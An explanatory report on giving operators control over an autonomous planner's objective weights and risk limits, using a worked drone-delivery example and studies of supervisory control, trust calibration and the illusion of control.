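# Operator control over an autonomous planner's settings: effects on trust, risk-taking and joint performance

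## What it means to control a planner's settings

An autonomous planner is software that chooses a route, a schedule or a sequence of actions by optimising a stated goal. Planners find paths for drones, divide search tasks among groups of unmanned vehicles and schedule satellite links. Most weigh several goals against each other, such as speed and safety. Designers usually decide how much each goal counts before the software goes into service, but they can leave some choices open as settings. These are numbers or options that a person can change, such as a goal's weight, a risk limit or a driving profile. The operator is the person who supervises the planner and may have permission to change its settings.

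Researchers disagree about whether operators should be allowed to change a planner's settings. Operators often know something about the current job that the designers could not have known, but they may also feel they have more control over the outcome than anyone has, and so accept too much risk. Few experiments have directly varied control over a planner's settings, so much of the evidence comes from gambling tasks, driving and forecasting, which are less similar to controlling a planner.

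One example is a supervised drone that carries parcels from a depot to a clinic. A planner picks the route, and a person at a desk watches the flight, perhaps along with several other flights. American regulators are moving towards this arrangement. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Under the proposal, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), "flight coordinators" would issue high-level commands through automated systems, and industry groups complained that this in effect rules out direct control by a pilot. The proposal's preamble, quoted in DroneXL's *new faa drone rules part 108 explained* (2025), describes the pilot's role as already shrinking and bound to shrink further as drones become more autonomous. The final rule went under regulatory review on 10 July 2026, and the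 FAA has until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a transport official told an industry event the rule would stay very close to the published text. Without direct control, a person can influence the flight only through the commands and settings that the software accepts.

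### Settings and other kinds of control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divided it into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, noticing when it fails or finishes, intervening, and learning from experience. The drone's operator could have any combination of these powers.

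An operator who controls a planner's settings specifies how bad a loss would be, or how much risk is permissible, and the planner works out the route. This differs from four other kinds of control. When operators approve plans, the planner proposes a route and the drone waits for their approval. Overriding means replacing all or part of the proposed route, for example by instructing the drone to turn back now or go round the school. Steering by hand bypasses the planner entirely. Choosing the machine's level of autonomy means deciding what it may do without the operator's permission.

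Changing a planner's settings is different from changing its autonomy. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains the difference with a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Engineers call it adjustable autonomy when an operator can move a machine up and down this scale during a mission. Changing the objective function, the formula by which the planner scores candidate plans, alters the kind of plan the software looks for but leaves its level of automation the same.

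Clare also divides decision-making into three roles: a moderator who keeps the process moving, a generator who produces feasible plans, and a decider who makes the final choice. In the simulator that Clare started from, the human was the moderator and did most of the deciding. The software did most of the generating, partly because operators could not change its criteria for evaluating plans. Letting operators change the settings gives them a larger share in generating plans, whereas approval gives them a share in deciding, and only among plans the software has already produced.

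Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, describe a version of the same simulator in which the operator can change the planner's settings. One operator supervises four unmanned vehicles, one of them armed. A panel lists five quantities: area coverage, search tasks, target tracking, destruction of hostile targets and fuel efficiency. Ticking a quantity gives it a weight of 1.0 in the objective function, and unticking it gives it 0.05. The designers chose checkboxes over sliders because people tend to adjust a number too little from its starting value. Operators can also accept, reject or modify the planner's schedules, and they must approve every weapons launch, but they cannot directly send an individual vehicle somewhere. Because the job combines settings, override and approval, an experiment on the effect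 of the settings has to hold the other two constant.

In *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues built a settings screen and a path-drawing screen for guiding a robot across ground where enemies may see it. The settings screen has three sliders, marked "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely", whose values always add up to 100. If an operator starts from an even split and raises "safely" to 60, the other two drop to 20 each, and the map immediately highlights the path that best fits the new values. On the path-drawing screen, the operator clicks waypoints for the robot's path to run through. An operator using the sliders sets priorities and lets the software work out the path, instead of choosing the path directly with waypoints. Shaikh and colleagues had not yet run a user study when they described the design, so the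 paper doesn't show that either screen works better.

An operator who overrides a route changes only that route and sees exactly what replaces it, whereas changing a setting affects every plan the software makes until somebody changes it back, including plans for situations that nobody had in mind at the time. This reach makes settings attractive to a person supervising many flights at once, but it also means that findings about override or approval don't automatically apply to settings.

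### How a weight changes a route

Suppose the drone's planner has found three routes to the clinic (the figures are invented). Route A stays over open fields, takes 60 minutes and has a 1% chance of losing the drone. Route B takes 45 minutes and has a 4% chance of losing it. Route C goes through a windy gap between hills, takes 35 minutes and has a 12% chance of losing it.

To choose among them the planner needs a single score. The usual recipe is a weighted sum: multiply each goal by a weight, which fixes how much it counts relative to the others, and add up the results. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) still describes this as the most common way to combine goals. For the drone the sum is

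cost = time in minutes + L × probability of loss

where L is the cost of losing the drone, expressed in minutes. Setting L at 400 means treating a lost drone as being as bad as 400 minutes of delay. The planner picks the route with the lowest cost, and L is the setting that the operator may change.

| Route | Minutes | Chance of loss | Cost at L = 120 | Cost at L = 130 | Cost at L = 400 | Cost at L = 600 |
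|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1% | 61.2 | 61.3 | 64 | 66 |
| B | 45 | 4% | 49.8 | 50.2 | 61 | 69 |
| C | 35 | 12% | 49.4 | 50.6 | 83 | 107 |

The switching points come from comparing adjacent options. Going from A to B saves 15 minutes and adds 3 percentage points of risk, which is worth it only if 0.03 × L is less than 15, or L is below 500. Going from B to C saves another 10 minutes and adds 8 points, which is worth it only if L is below 125. The planner therefore takes C when L is under 125, B when L is between 125 and 500, and A when L is above 500.

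The planner's choice changes only at certain values of L, the stated penalty for a crash. Lowering L from 400 to 130 removes two thirds of the penalty without changing the choice, but lowering it further to 120 triples the chance of losing the drone, from 4% to 12%. An operator who has just made the large, harmless adjustment has some reason to expect the small one to be harmless too. A display that shows only the planner's total score would hardly change when the risk tripled, because B and C both score 50 at the switching point. The operator needs to see the time and the risk separately.

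Real planners usually have many more than three routes to choose from, which makes the steps smaller, but evenly spaced weights may not give evenly spaced plans. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) compares the trade-offs from uniformly spaced weights with those from weights picked by an algorithm. The aim is to have a near-optimal plan ready for any weights a user might ask for. A designer could use such a method to decide which dial positions to offer.

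The example needs a true value of L, meaning the number that the people who bear the loss would settle on if they thought it through. Sheridan harshly criticized this idea, arguing that with real people and real processes a precise objective function is seldom if ever available, and that operators typically do not even know which combinations of results are achievable. The objection has force, but it matters less in this example. If the drone's owners can say only that a loss is worth between 150 and 450 minutes, B is the right route throughout that range and they don't need a better figure. They would need one only if L were close to a value at which the best route changes.

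If the true L is 400, the total for route B is equivalent to 61 minutes, compared with 64 for A and 83 for C. An operator who sets L four times too high, at 1,600, gets route A and wastes the equivalent of 3 minutes a trip, while one who sets it four times too low, at 100, gets route C and wastes 22. Too bold a setting is therefore much worse than too cautious a one in this example, but that depends on the numbers. If the true L were 130, choosing C by mistake would waste less than half a minute, and choosing A would waste 11 minutes.

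The difference is clearer over 20 trips, which the drone has a 0.44 probability of surviving if it always flies B (0.96²⁰) and a 0.08 probability of surviving if it always flies C. Yet an operator who switches to C has a slightly better than even chance of completing the first five trips with the drone intact, each 10 minutes faster than before, so a setting that is much too bold will quite often seem successful at first.

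### Weights and risk limits

A fourth route, D, takes 55 minutes with a 2.4% chance of loss. It sits between A and B, and an operator might well want it, but the planner won't choose it at any value of L. D beats A only when L is below about 357 and beats B only when L is above 625, so at least one of them always beats D. D comes closest at L = 500, where its weighted total is 67 and the other two are at 65.

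D is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other route is better on one goal without being worse on another. A is safer but slower, and B is faster but riskier. Yet a planner that picks the route with the lowest weighted sum of risk and time will never choose D, whatever the weights. If time is plotted against risk, the straight line from A to B passes through 53 minutes at D's risk of 2.4%. D takes 55 minutes, so it lies above the line, and either A or B always has a lower weighted sum.

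Robot designers encounter this problem in very simple surroundings. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, computed paths past two obstacles, trading length against clearance. Many good compromises passed between the obstacles or around them, but the weighted sum found only a small subset. They stress that finer tuning does not help, because no weights produce the missing paths. An operator who can set the weights freely and knows which route is best may therefore still be unable to make the planner choose it.

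Wilde and colleagues study a remedy that scores a plan by its largest weighted term, plus a tiny term that breaks ties. Suppose the drone's planner minimises whichever is larger, the minutes or 2,000 times the chance of loss. A then scores 60, B 80, C 240 and D 55, so the planner chooses D. Every Pareto-optimal plan can now be selected by some choice of weights, and the operator has no more settings to handle than before. But for planners that search a network of path segments, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

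The other remedy is to cap the risk instead of penalising it. A chance constraint requires the probability of failure to stay at or below a limit, and the planner optimises everything else within that limit. If the operator asks for the fastest route with at most a 3% chance of loss, the drone's planner rules out B and C and takes D. It takes A when the limit is at least 1% but under 2.4%, D from 2.4% to just under 4%, B from 4% to just under 12%, and C from 12% upwards. The operator can now get every route, but the risk still changes in steps. Raising the limit from 11% to 12% triples it, just as lowering L from 130 to 120 did.

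Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, built a planner around limits of this sort so that users could command a vehicle in terms they understand. In their running example, a passenger in a small automated aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, via a scenic area. The passenger accepts a 1% chance that the itinerary fails, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Each limit Δ applies to a set of requirements, and the planner must keep the probability of meeting all of them at 1 − Δ or higher. The passenger cannot set a limit of zero, because there is always some chance of a gust strong enough to push the aircraft off course.

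Ono and colleagues also explain that a heavy penalty for failure makes a planner avoid it more but cannot guarantee any limit on its probability. If a storm adds 4 percentage points to the risk of every route, the drone's planner with L at 400 still picks B, now with an 8% chance of loss, because every alternative has become worse too. With a limit of 3%, it finds no permissible route, and the drone stays on the ground until someone decides otherwise. A similar problem arose with the tick boxes in the unmanned-vehicle simulator. An unticked goal normally kept a weight of 0.05, but Clare and colleagues set the weight for an unticked target-destruction goal to exactly 0, because even a small weight could have let the software plan an attack the operator had not permitted.

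One weakness of limits is that the planner ignores differences in risk below them. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) makes this point about earlier planners, which treated risk only as a threshold. Even if route A took only one second longer than D, a planner with a 3% limit would choose D, despite its extra 1.4 points of risk. Designers can avoid this by combining the limit with L. With a 3% limit, the drone's planner takes D when L is 300 and A when L is 400.

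Another weakness is that the actual risk may differ from the limit the operator enters. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) addresses the problem that planners with a risk limit tend to be over-cautious, with actual risk below what the user allowed. Its method runs several planners in parallel under different limits, estimates the risk of each resulting path, and uses the least cautious one that still respects the original limit. Without a correction like this, operators have a reason to enter numbers they do not mean. If the drone's planner overestimates every risk by half, for example, a limit of 3% yields A, and an operator who wants D learns to enter 4%. When a software update corrects the estimates, 4% yields B.

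The operator also has to know whether the limit applies to each trip or to a series of trips. A 3% limit on each trip allows route D, but a drone that flies D 20 times has only a 0.62 probability of surviving every trip. If the operator had instead set a 20% limit on the chance of loss over 20 trips, all on the same route, only A would have qualified.

### Trust, control and excessive risk

Whether a setting does good or harm also depends on what the operator believes about the planner. Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the planner when something is at stake. *Trust in automation*, a widely cited review by Lee and See, defines it slightly differently, as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both definitions distinguish trust from reliance, which is the operator's actual behavior in accepting, changing or rejecting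 the planner's output. Lee and See observe that an operator may trust the planner and still not use it because engaging it takes more time or effort than the situation allows.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the planner is. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust" and too little "distrust", and they describe harm from each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. More trust is therefore not always better, so a study that shows only that control over settings raises trust has not shown a benefit.

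Settings make calibration harder to judge, because the planner's output depends partly on the operator. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust distinguishes among the parts of a system. The drone's operator might trust the planner's route search completely, doubt its estimates of wind damage, and lower L to compensate for estimates that seem too pessimistic. A single rating of "trust in the planner" would combine those attitudes with the operator's confidence in the value they just entered.

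Perceived control is how far a person believes they can influence an outcome, whether or not they can. When it exceeds real control, psychologists call this an illusion of control. Sense of agency is narrower. It is the feeling of having caused a particular effect through one's own action, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. The drone's operator has real control over the odds, since choosing A instead of C cuts the chance of loss from 12% to 1%. Once the drone is in the air, the setting does nothing to protect it from gusts. An operator who moves L from 400 to 130 has not influenced the flight at all, but may well feel some responsibility for its safe arrival.

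Risk-taking is excessive when an operator chooses more risk than the people who bear the consequences would choose if they knew the true probabilities. For owners whose true L is 400, B is not excessive, although it is four times as likely as A to end in a crash. C is excessive for them, even on the 88 trips in 100 when the drone returns. The outcome of a single flight therefore cannot show whether the risk was excessive. An operator can reach C by undervaluing the drone, or by valuing it correctly but lowering L in the belief that the planner exaggerates the danger.

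The definition also depends on who bears the consequences, and often that is not the operator. Sheridan noted that a supervisor has to mediate between personal wishes and what a boss or co-worker wants or a regulation requires. If the people living under route B would count a crash as equivalent to 900 minutes, B is already excessive by their standard and only A is acceptable. Departing from instructions does not by itself show that an operator's risk-taking is excessive. In a small study by Forest and colleagues, summarised by Clare and colleagues, operators applied their own risk tolerances to a task whose instructions stressed only time and target value, and they may have been right to do so.

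A bold setting can also be the correct one. Suppose the parcel is a medicine, and each minute of delay matters four times as much as usual. The drone's value hasn't changed, so L, which is measured in minutes, falls from 400 to 100. The total for C is now 47 minutes, against 49 for B, so an operator who knows what is in the parcel and chooses C does better than a planner with L fixed at 400.

That possibility is the reason to measure joint performance, which is the result the operator and planner achieve together, and to compare it with what either achieves alone. The comparison needs a standard that the operator did not choose, because every route the planner returns is the best one available when judged by the operator's own L.

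### Three positions

One position is that operators should control the settings, because they know things about changes in the mission and the value of what is at stake that no designer could write into the objective function beforehand. The opposing position is that they should not, because people who feel in charge of a risk tend to accept too much of it, and a small change to a setting that looks harmless can triple the danger. A middle position is that operators should have limited control, either by adjusting the settings within bounds set by someone else or by letting the planner learn suitable settings from their choices.

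## The case for giving operators control

Most people who argue for operator control are engineers who build software for supervising unmanned vehicles. They argue that designers can't foresee everything that will matter on a job, and that nobody can write down all their goals in advance. In their view, settings let the operator supply some of what is missing, and watching the plans change teaches the operator how the planner works.

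### What designers leave out

Clare and colleagues call optimisation algorithms "notoriously 'brittle'", meaning that a planner considers only the measurable quantities its designers judged critical, usually with weights the designers fixed. When something else starts to matter, the planner keeps optimising the old formula, and its output may look normal. The parcel drone's planner, for instance, weighs minutes against the chance of a crash but has no variable for what is in the box.

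Designers could add one, and probably would after the first bad flight. The second step of the argument is that this patching never ends. Clare and colleagues cite a scheduler that Howe and colleagues built for the US Air Force's satellite control network, where no schedule could satisfy every constraint. The software recommended schedules, and a person chose which violations to accept and made room for emergencies. Howe and colleagues thought it would be hard to code that person's judgement beforehand, because people's evaluations are probably nonlinear (a second missed contact may be far worse than the first) and the algorithm never has all the information.

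Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, makes the same argument about instructions in general, which "cannot be exhaustive if they are to be efficient". A captain who calls a Hail Mary, a long and desperate pass in American football, doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, because everyone on the field shares rules and priorities that go far beyond the instruction. Miller calls this shared set a "backplane". Machines have small parts of one, such as a drone's default of returning to a set point when it loses the control signal, but encoding a full and consistent set is as hard as giving a machine common sense.

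This argument also counts against settings, because if nobody can write their goals down in full, a single dial won't capture them either. The best reply is that the operator only needs to correct the formula for today's job.

### Passing on what the planner lacks

Suppose the drone's cargo becomes irreplaceable, such as a tissue sample that no one can take again, and losing it is now as bad as a 700-minute delay, up from 400. A planner with L fixed at 400 still flies route B, which totals 45 + 0.04 × 700 = 73 minutes when the risk of loss is included. An operator who raises L to 700 gets route A, which totals 60 + 0.01 × 700 = 67 minutes. The flight takes 15 minutes longer, but the chance of loss falls from 4% to 1%, for a net gain equivalent to 6 minutes. The operator doesn't need to set L to exactly 700, because any value above 500 produces route A. The gain grows with the stakes, from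 0.3 minutes if the true L is 510 to 15 minutes if it is 1,000.

Changing L works here whatever the reason, even if the designers never thought of it. The cargo might be precious, the drone might be the depot's last working one, or there might be a festival under the flight path. The planner will keep using the new L when it replans, so somebody has to change it back before the next ordinary parcel.

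*Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning* (Lin and Goodrich, 2015) describes a tool built for the same purpose in wilderness rescue, where a small camera drone looks for a missing person. The searcher drags an endpoint across a map and moves a slider to set how many minutes the drone should take to get there, and the planner redraws the path immediately. If a ground team finds a piece of clothing, the searcher can put the endpoint on that spot. The endpoint and slider set constraints on place and time rather than weights, but they also let the searcher add information "only available to or understandable by the expert".

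In their experiment, 26 students planned one-hour flights over two maps. They steered by hand, joined standard search patterns together, or used the tool. A path's score was its probability of finding the missing person, as a percentage of the best anyone achieved on that map. Hand steering averaged 59, patterns 73 and the tool 95. The planner on its own scored 96 on the simpler map and 78 on the harder one. With the tool, 23 of the 26 participants beat the planner on the simpler map and 24 did on the harder one.

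Other results in Lin and Goodrich weaken this apparent support for the position. A slower algorithm with no human input beat the average participant by about 5 points on the harder map. A single human input (one endpoint, with the best of three tries) scored about 99 on both maps, better than nearly all the participants, most of whom gave more inputs. The students also had no information relevant to the score beyond what was on the maps. They helped by spotting poor large-scale plans, which a better algorithm can also avoid. The experiment didn't test whether people can help by supplying information that no algorithm can work out, such as the fact that someone has found a jacket.

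### Learning from the changes

Operators in earlier studies complained that they couldn't tell how the software arrived at its plans. Clare and colleagues suggest that letting operators change the objective function in real time could make the planning more transparent. In the drone example, an operator who raises L from 100 to 700 sees the route change from C to B and then to A. With fixed settings, the operator sees only one route and can't tell how close the alternatives were.

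Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that nobody can follow everything automation is doing and still save effort, so the instructions a person gives should determine what the machine reports back. A dial fits this approach fairly well, because the operator sees the effect of the change they have just made and can ignore the rest.

The evidence that people learn this way is thin. Many of the students in Lin and Goodrich's experiment were surprised by the planner's paths. If they put the endpoint in one region, the drone might spend most of the flight in another because that path scored higher. The instant display helped participants work out why, but in some planning sessions they struggled with the slider. Afterwards, 27% said that the stock patterns had made the best paths, although every participant had done better with the tool. Choosing what to look at may not help much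 either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that more transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but that letting them choose the level was no better than fixing it.

Operators also can't learn some things from the dial, such as whether the planner's risk estimates are right. If route B's chance of loss is really 8% and the planner estimates it at 4%, every dial setting shows a route computed from the same wrong number.

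### Playbook

The best-known interface in this tradition, Playbook, treats the planner as a subordinate. Miller and colleagues developed it around the idea of a "play", borrowed from sports teams: a short name for a task whose general shape everyone already knows. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five ways to instruct a subordinate: state a goal, give a full or partial plan, forbid certain actions or states, require certain actions or states, or give priorities.

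Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of a play called "Overfly target", which means flying a sensor close to a target and taking images. An operator can call the whole play and leave the details to the software. They can also call its parts, such as getting airborne and then flying to the target, or go down another level and give the waypoints one at a time.

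A prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft worked like this:

1. The operator picks one of three missions, for instance "Airfield Denial".
2. They supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, usually by clicking on a map.
3. They choose the aircraft or leave that to the software.
4. If they want more say, they open up parts of the plan and constrain them, for example by requiring the aircraft to fly in formation.
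5. They press "Finish Plan", and the software fills in the rest or reports that the plan is impossible, perhaps because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

Five selections by the operator could be enough to make a workable plan for several aircraft. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a Playbook-like interface. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, waypoints or both, and the flexible interface improved performance.

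Most of this is quite different from changing a weight. The closest method is setting priorities, which Miller calls "policy" and built into a separate system for allocating battlefield bandwidth. A commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but 0.8 if the request comes from a reconnaissance task and the information is going from a particular satellite to a particular division. The software checks each request against these statements, normally starting with the most specific, and the first match sets its importance. Miller recommends policy when a supervisor has to give orders well ahead and can't predict the circumstances, which is also the situation with the strongest argument for giving the drone's operator control of L.

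Clare and colleagues object that Playbook lets operators choose among ready-made plays but not tell the planner directly what they want, which may be too limiting when conditions change quickly. This objection applies more to the plays than to policy. Miller's own concern is that delegating can make more work than it saves, as it can with a badly trained subordinate. When Miller described these prototypes, nobody had yet run rigorous trials of whether they improved performance.

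### The adverb palette

Goodrich's group works directly on trade-offs. The three sliders for "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" belong to a family of designs called the adverb palette. *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) explains how the software turns a mixture of adverbs into a path.

The planner first computes a set of Pareto-optimal paths and draws them all in grey. Each adverb on the palette is a coloured circle, and the operator mixes them by dragging colours onto a smaller dab. One drag of "quickly" and four of "safely" make a mixture of 20% "quickly" and 80% "safely". The software rescales the paths' scores on each goal so that the worst path scores 0 and the best scores 1. It then treats the mixture and each path's scores as arrows and highlights the path whose arrow is closest in direction to the mixture's. It measures closeness by cosine similarity,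 which is 1 for arrows with the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles.

This rule can select paths that a weighted sum cannot. Among the drone's four routes, D scores 0.2 for quickness and 0.87 for safety. That ratio is almost exactly the 20:80 mixture, so the palette would select D, which no value of L could do.

But the scores depend on which other paths are in the set. With an even mixture of "quickly" and "safely", the drone takes route B. If closing the gap between the hills removes route C, the software rescales the remaining three, and the same mixture gives D, although neither B nor D has changed. With L at 400, the planner picks B in both cases. So an operator who has learned what an even mixture means on one map may have to learn it again on the next.

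Shaikh and Goodrich compared the palette with the sliders, plain waypoints and the prism, a triangle of blended colours, in a test with 24 people. Each task came with a written order, such as that it was critical for the robot to take a quick and safe path. Accuracy, measured as the cosine similarity between the trade-off in the order and the one the participant selected, was at least 90% for the palette, the sliders and the prism. Waypoints were less accurate, slower and more tiring, and participants liked the palette best of the four.

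That's an encouraging sign that people can turn an instruction into a setting, but the measure is lenient. If the order calls for an even split between two adverbs, a person who gives one three times the share of the other still scores 89%. The orders also specified what to prioritize, so the study doesn't show whether operators would choose a sensible trade-off on their own.

### Writing the operator's wishes into a cost map

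*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent design that lets people adjust the planner's costs at a particular place. It was developed for telepresence robots, which carry a camera around so a remote person can look around. In the team's previous system, the robot returned to its own path as soon as the person stopped steering, and users said this felt like fighting the robot.

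In the new system the planner divides the ground into a grid and gives every cell a cost from 0 to 255. Obstacles cost 255 and nearby cells somewhat less, and the planner searches for the lowest-cost path to the goal. To shift the path, the operator holds a trigger, tilts the joystick left or right and lets go. The software then adds a "cost valley" on that side, a strip of lower-cost ground that runs in the robot's general direction of travel. The planner's new path tends to follow the valley. The operator's input can never reduce a cell's cost below the value set by obstacles alone. A separate lever caps the robot's speed anywhere from a standstill to 1.5 metres a second.

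Kalliokoski and colleagues compared this with control switching, in which the robot drives itself until the person presses a button and steers by hand. Participants wore a headset and took a simulated robot through a forest with pools of toxic waste, which they could detect but the robot's planner could not. Their commands took effect after a one-second delay, as they might over a network. In the second study, participants also had to spot animals along the way, and a Geiger counter sound replaced the green glow that had marked the waste. Each study had 20 people in its final sample, and everyone tried both methods.

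| | Study 1, cost map | Study 1, switching | Study 2, cost map | Study 2, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload score | 48.5 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Toxic exposure | 55.4 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Time in seconds | 283 | 287 | 324 | 335 |
| Rating of felt control | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.45 | 5.65 |
| People who preferred it | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had expected the cost map to reduce workload, and it didn't. For most measures, their analysis favoured no real difference, although the evidence on toxic exposure in the second study was weaker. This counts against the idea that acting through the planner is easier than taking over from it, at least for one robot on one short trip. It is little evidence about whether human input is worth having, because both methods allowed it and nobody tested the robot alone. The studies also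 didn't test one person supervising many robots, where settings should have the advantage.

### Household robots and the sense of agency

Some advocates also care about how control feels. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people at an American university about four versions of a household robot. Participants watched a video and read descriptions but didn't use a robot. They answered six questions about each version on a scale from 1 to 5, covering matters such as control, predictability and responsibility.

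The researchers used the answers to build a statistical model of the sense of agency. It predicts a score of 3.4 for a robot that the user drives by remote control, 2.5 for one that the user programs, and 1.5 for a fully autonomous robot with the manufacturer's program. The user-programmed robot also acts on its own, so Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency over an autonomous machine if they program it themselves. "Much" seems a little generous for a score below the middle of the scale, but the one-point gap between the two autonomous robots is large.

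It is unclear how far this result applies to a planner's settings, because "programming" meant teaching the robot by demonstration. Users could also take over with a controller if they didn't like what the robot did, which may partly explain the higher score.

Preferences changed with the stakes. For watering plants and fetching the mail, people mostly ranked the autonomous and user-programmed robots highest. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the remote-controlled robot first and the fully autonomous one last. So when risk was high, these people wanted more control, specifically to drive the robot themselves. But some participants marked the remote-controlled robot down because they doubted they could control it well.

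### What the operator has to bring

Settings help only if the operator knows something relevant that the planner doesn't and can express it as a setting. The toxic pools met the first condition by design. In ordinary work, what the operator knows will vary from day to day, and on a routine flight the drone's operator may know nothing that the designers didn't.

Operators who know the situation well can still fail to translate that knowledge into settings. Clare and colleagues cite a study by Hanson and colleagues in which people planning drone routes tended to think about tactical objectives, not numbers. The drone's operator may know that the tissue sample is irreplaceable and still have to decide whether losing it is as bad as 450 minutes of delay or 700. Raising L from 400 to 450 feels like a response to that knowledge, but it leaves the drone on route B.

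The setting that operators can change may also be the wrong one for the problem. Suppose the operator hears that gusts have doubled the risk on route B to 8%. Route A is now the best choice at the true L of 400, with a cost of 64 against 77 for B. If L is the only setting, the operator can get route A by raising it to 600. But the planner will then be too cautious on every other flight where its risk estimates were right, and whoever takes over the desk will find L set for more valuable cargo, although the operator raised it because of the wind.

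## The case that control invites too much risk

The operator who raised L because of gusts had judged the danger correctly and lacked only a good way to give the planner that information. The case against operator control concerns people who misjudge the danger, or who judge it correctly and accept it because somebody else will bear the consequences. It draws mainly on research into gambling, road safety and trust at work, and combines five mechanisms. Several can affect the same operator, but their predictions differ, so an experiment could support one and count against another.

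### The illusion of control

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer published six studies of how people behave in games of chance. She defined the illusion of control as expecting to succeed more often than the true odds justify. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe the best-known of the six. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards picturing football players. The experimenter let 27 buyers choose their own card and gave each of another 26 a card matching one that somebody had chosen. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

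In another of the studies, people learned their ticket's three numbers either one at a time over several days or all at once. They could then swap the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who had learned the numbers gradually, 64% kept the old ticket, compared with 32% of those who had learned them all at once. This result is more relevant to a planner, because the people who kept their tickets turned down a better chance of winning.

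Langer's explanation was that people confuse skill with chance. In *The illusion of control*, Langer (2013) writes that a person's actions affect the outcome in a skilled task but not in a game of luck. Wohl and Enzle, in *Deployment of Personal Luck*, divide the confusion into two mistaken beliefs, that a chance event is controllable and that one has the ability to control it. Langer found that choice, involvement, competition and familiarity encourage the confusion, and later work with Roth found that an early run of success does too.

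A planner's settings can have all of these. The drone's operator chooses L, watches the flight, uses the same panel every day and may compare delivery times with a colleague. Early success is likely too, since the drone comes back 88% of the time even on route C. Frequent good outcomes alone can make people feel in control. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* describes a task in which people press one of two keys and hope to see a happy face. If the face appears 75% of the time whichever key they press, they report some control, but at 25% they report little or none.

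Langer's method of matching tickets could be adapted to test whether the illusion of control affects operators. One operator sets L, a second receives the same value and route, and both estimate the chance of losing the drone. If the illusion affects them, the operator who set L will give the lower estimate.

There are reasons to doubt that control will invite too much risk. The price Langer's buyers wanted for their tickets isn't a measure of how likely they thought they were to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2020) points out that they may have liked the player on the card they chose, or feared they would regret selling a winning ticket. The paper's 17 experiments found that choice rarely makes people feel more likely to win. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) found no effect. A team quoted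 in the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) had already failed four times to reproduce Langer's result.

Klusowski and colleagues suggest instead that some people already believe one option is luckier, and that having a choice lets them pick it. That would weaken Langer's theory, but it wouldn't make settings safe. An operator who already thinks the planner exaggerates wind damage could use a dial to change the route.

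### How large the error has to be

Suppose that the true L is 400 and that the operator's supervision does nothing to prevent a crash. The operator believes that it multiplies every route's chance of loss by some factor k, and so tries to minimise

minutes + 400 × k × probability of loss

This is what the planner does when L is 400k. An operator who believes supervision halves the losses will therefore enter 200, and one who believes it cuts them to a quarter will enter 100.

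| Route | True cost | Believed cost if supervision halves losses | Believed cost if supervision quarters losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 62 | 61 |
| B | 61 | 53 | 49 |
| C | 83 | 59 | 47 |

The operator who believes in halving still picks B, so the illusion does no harm. The operator who believes in quartering picks C, at a true cost of 83 instead of 61. The choice switches from B to C when 400k drops below 125, which means a k of about 0.31. An experimenter would have to record beliefs to detect the first operator's bias, and routes as well to tell that only the second operator's bias did harm.

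*Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* reports a similar result. People whom the experimenters had led to feel in control were overconfident when they entered a contest and stayed in it longer, but they didn't place larger bets.

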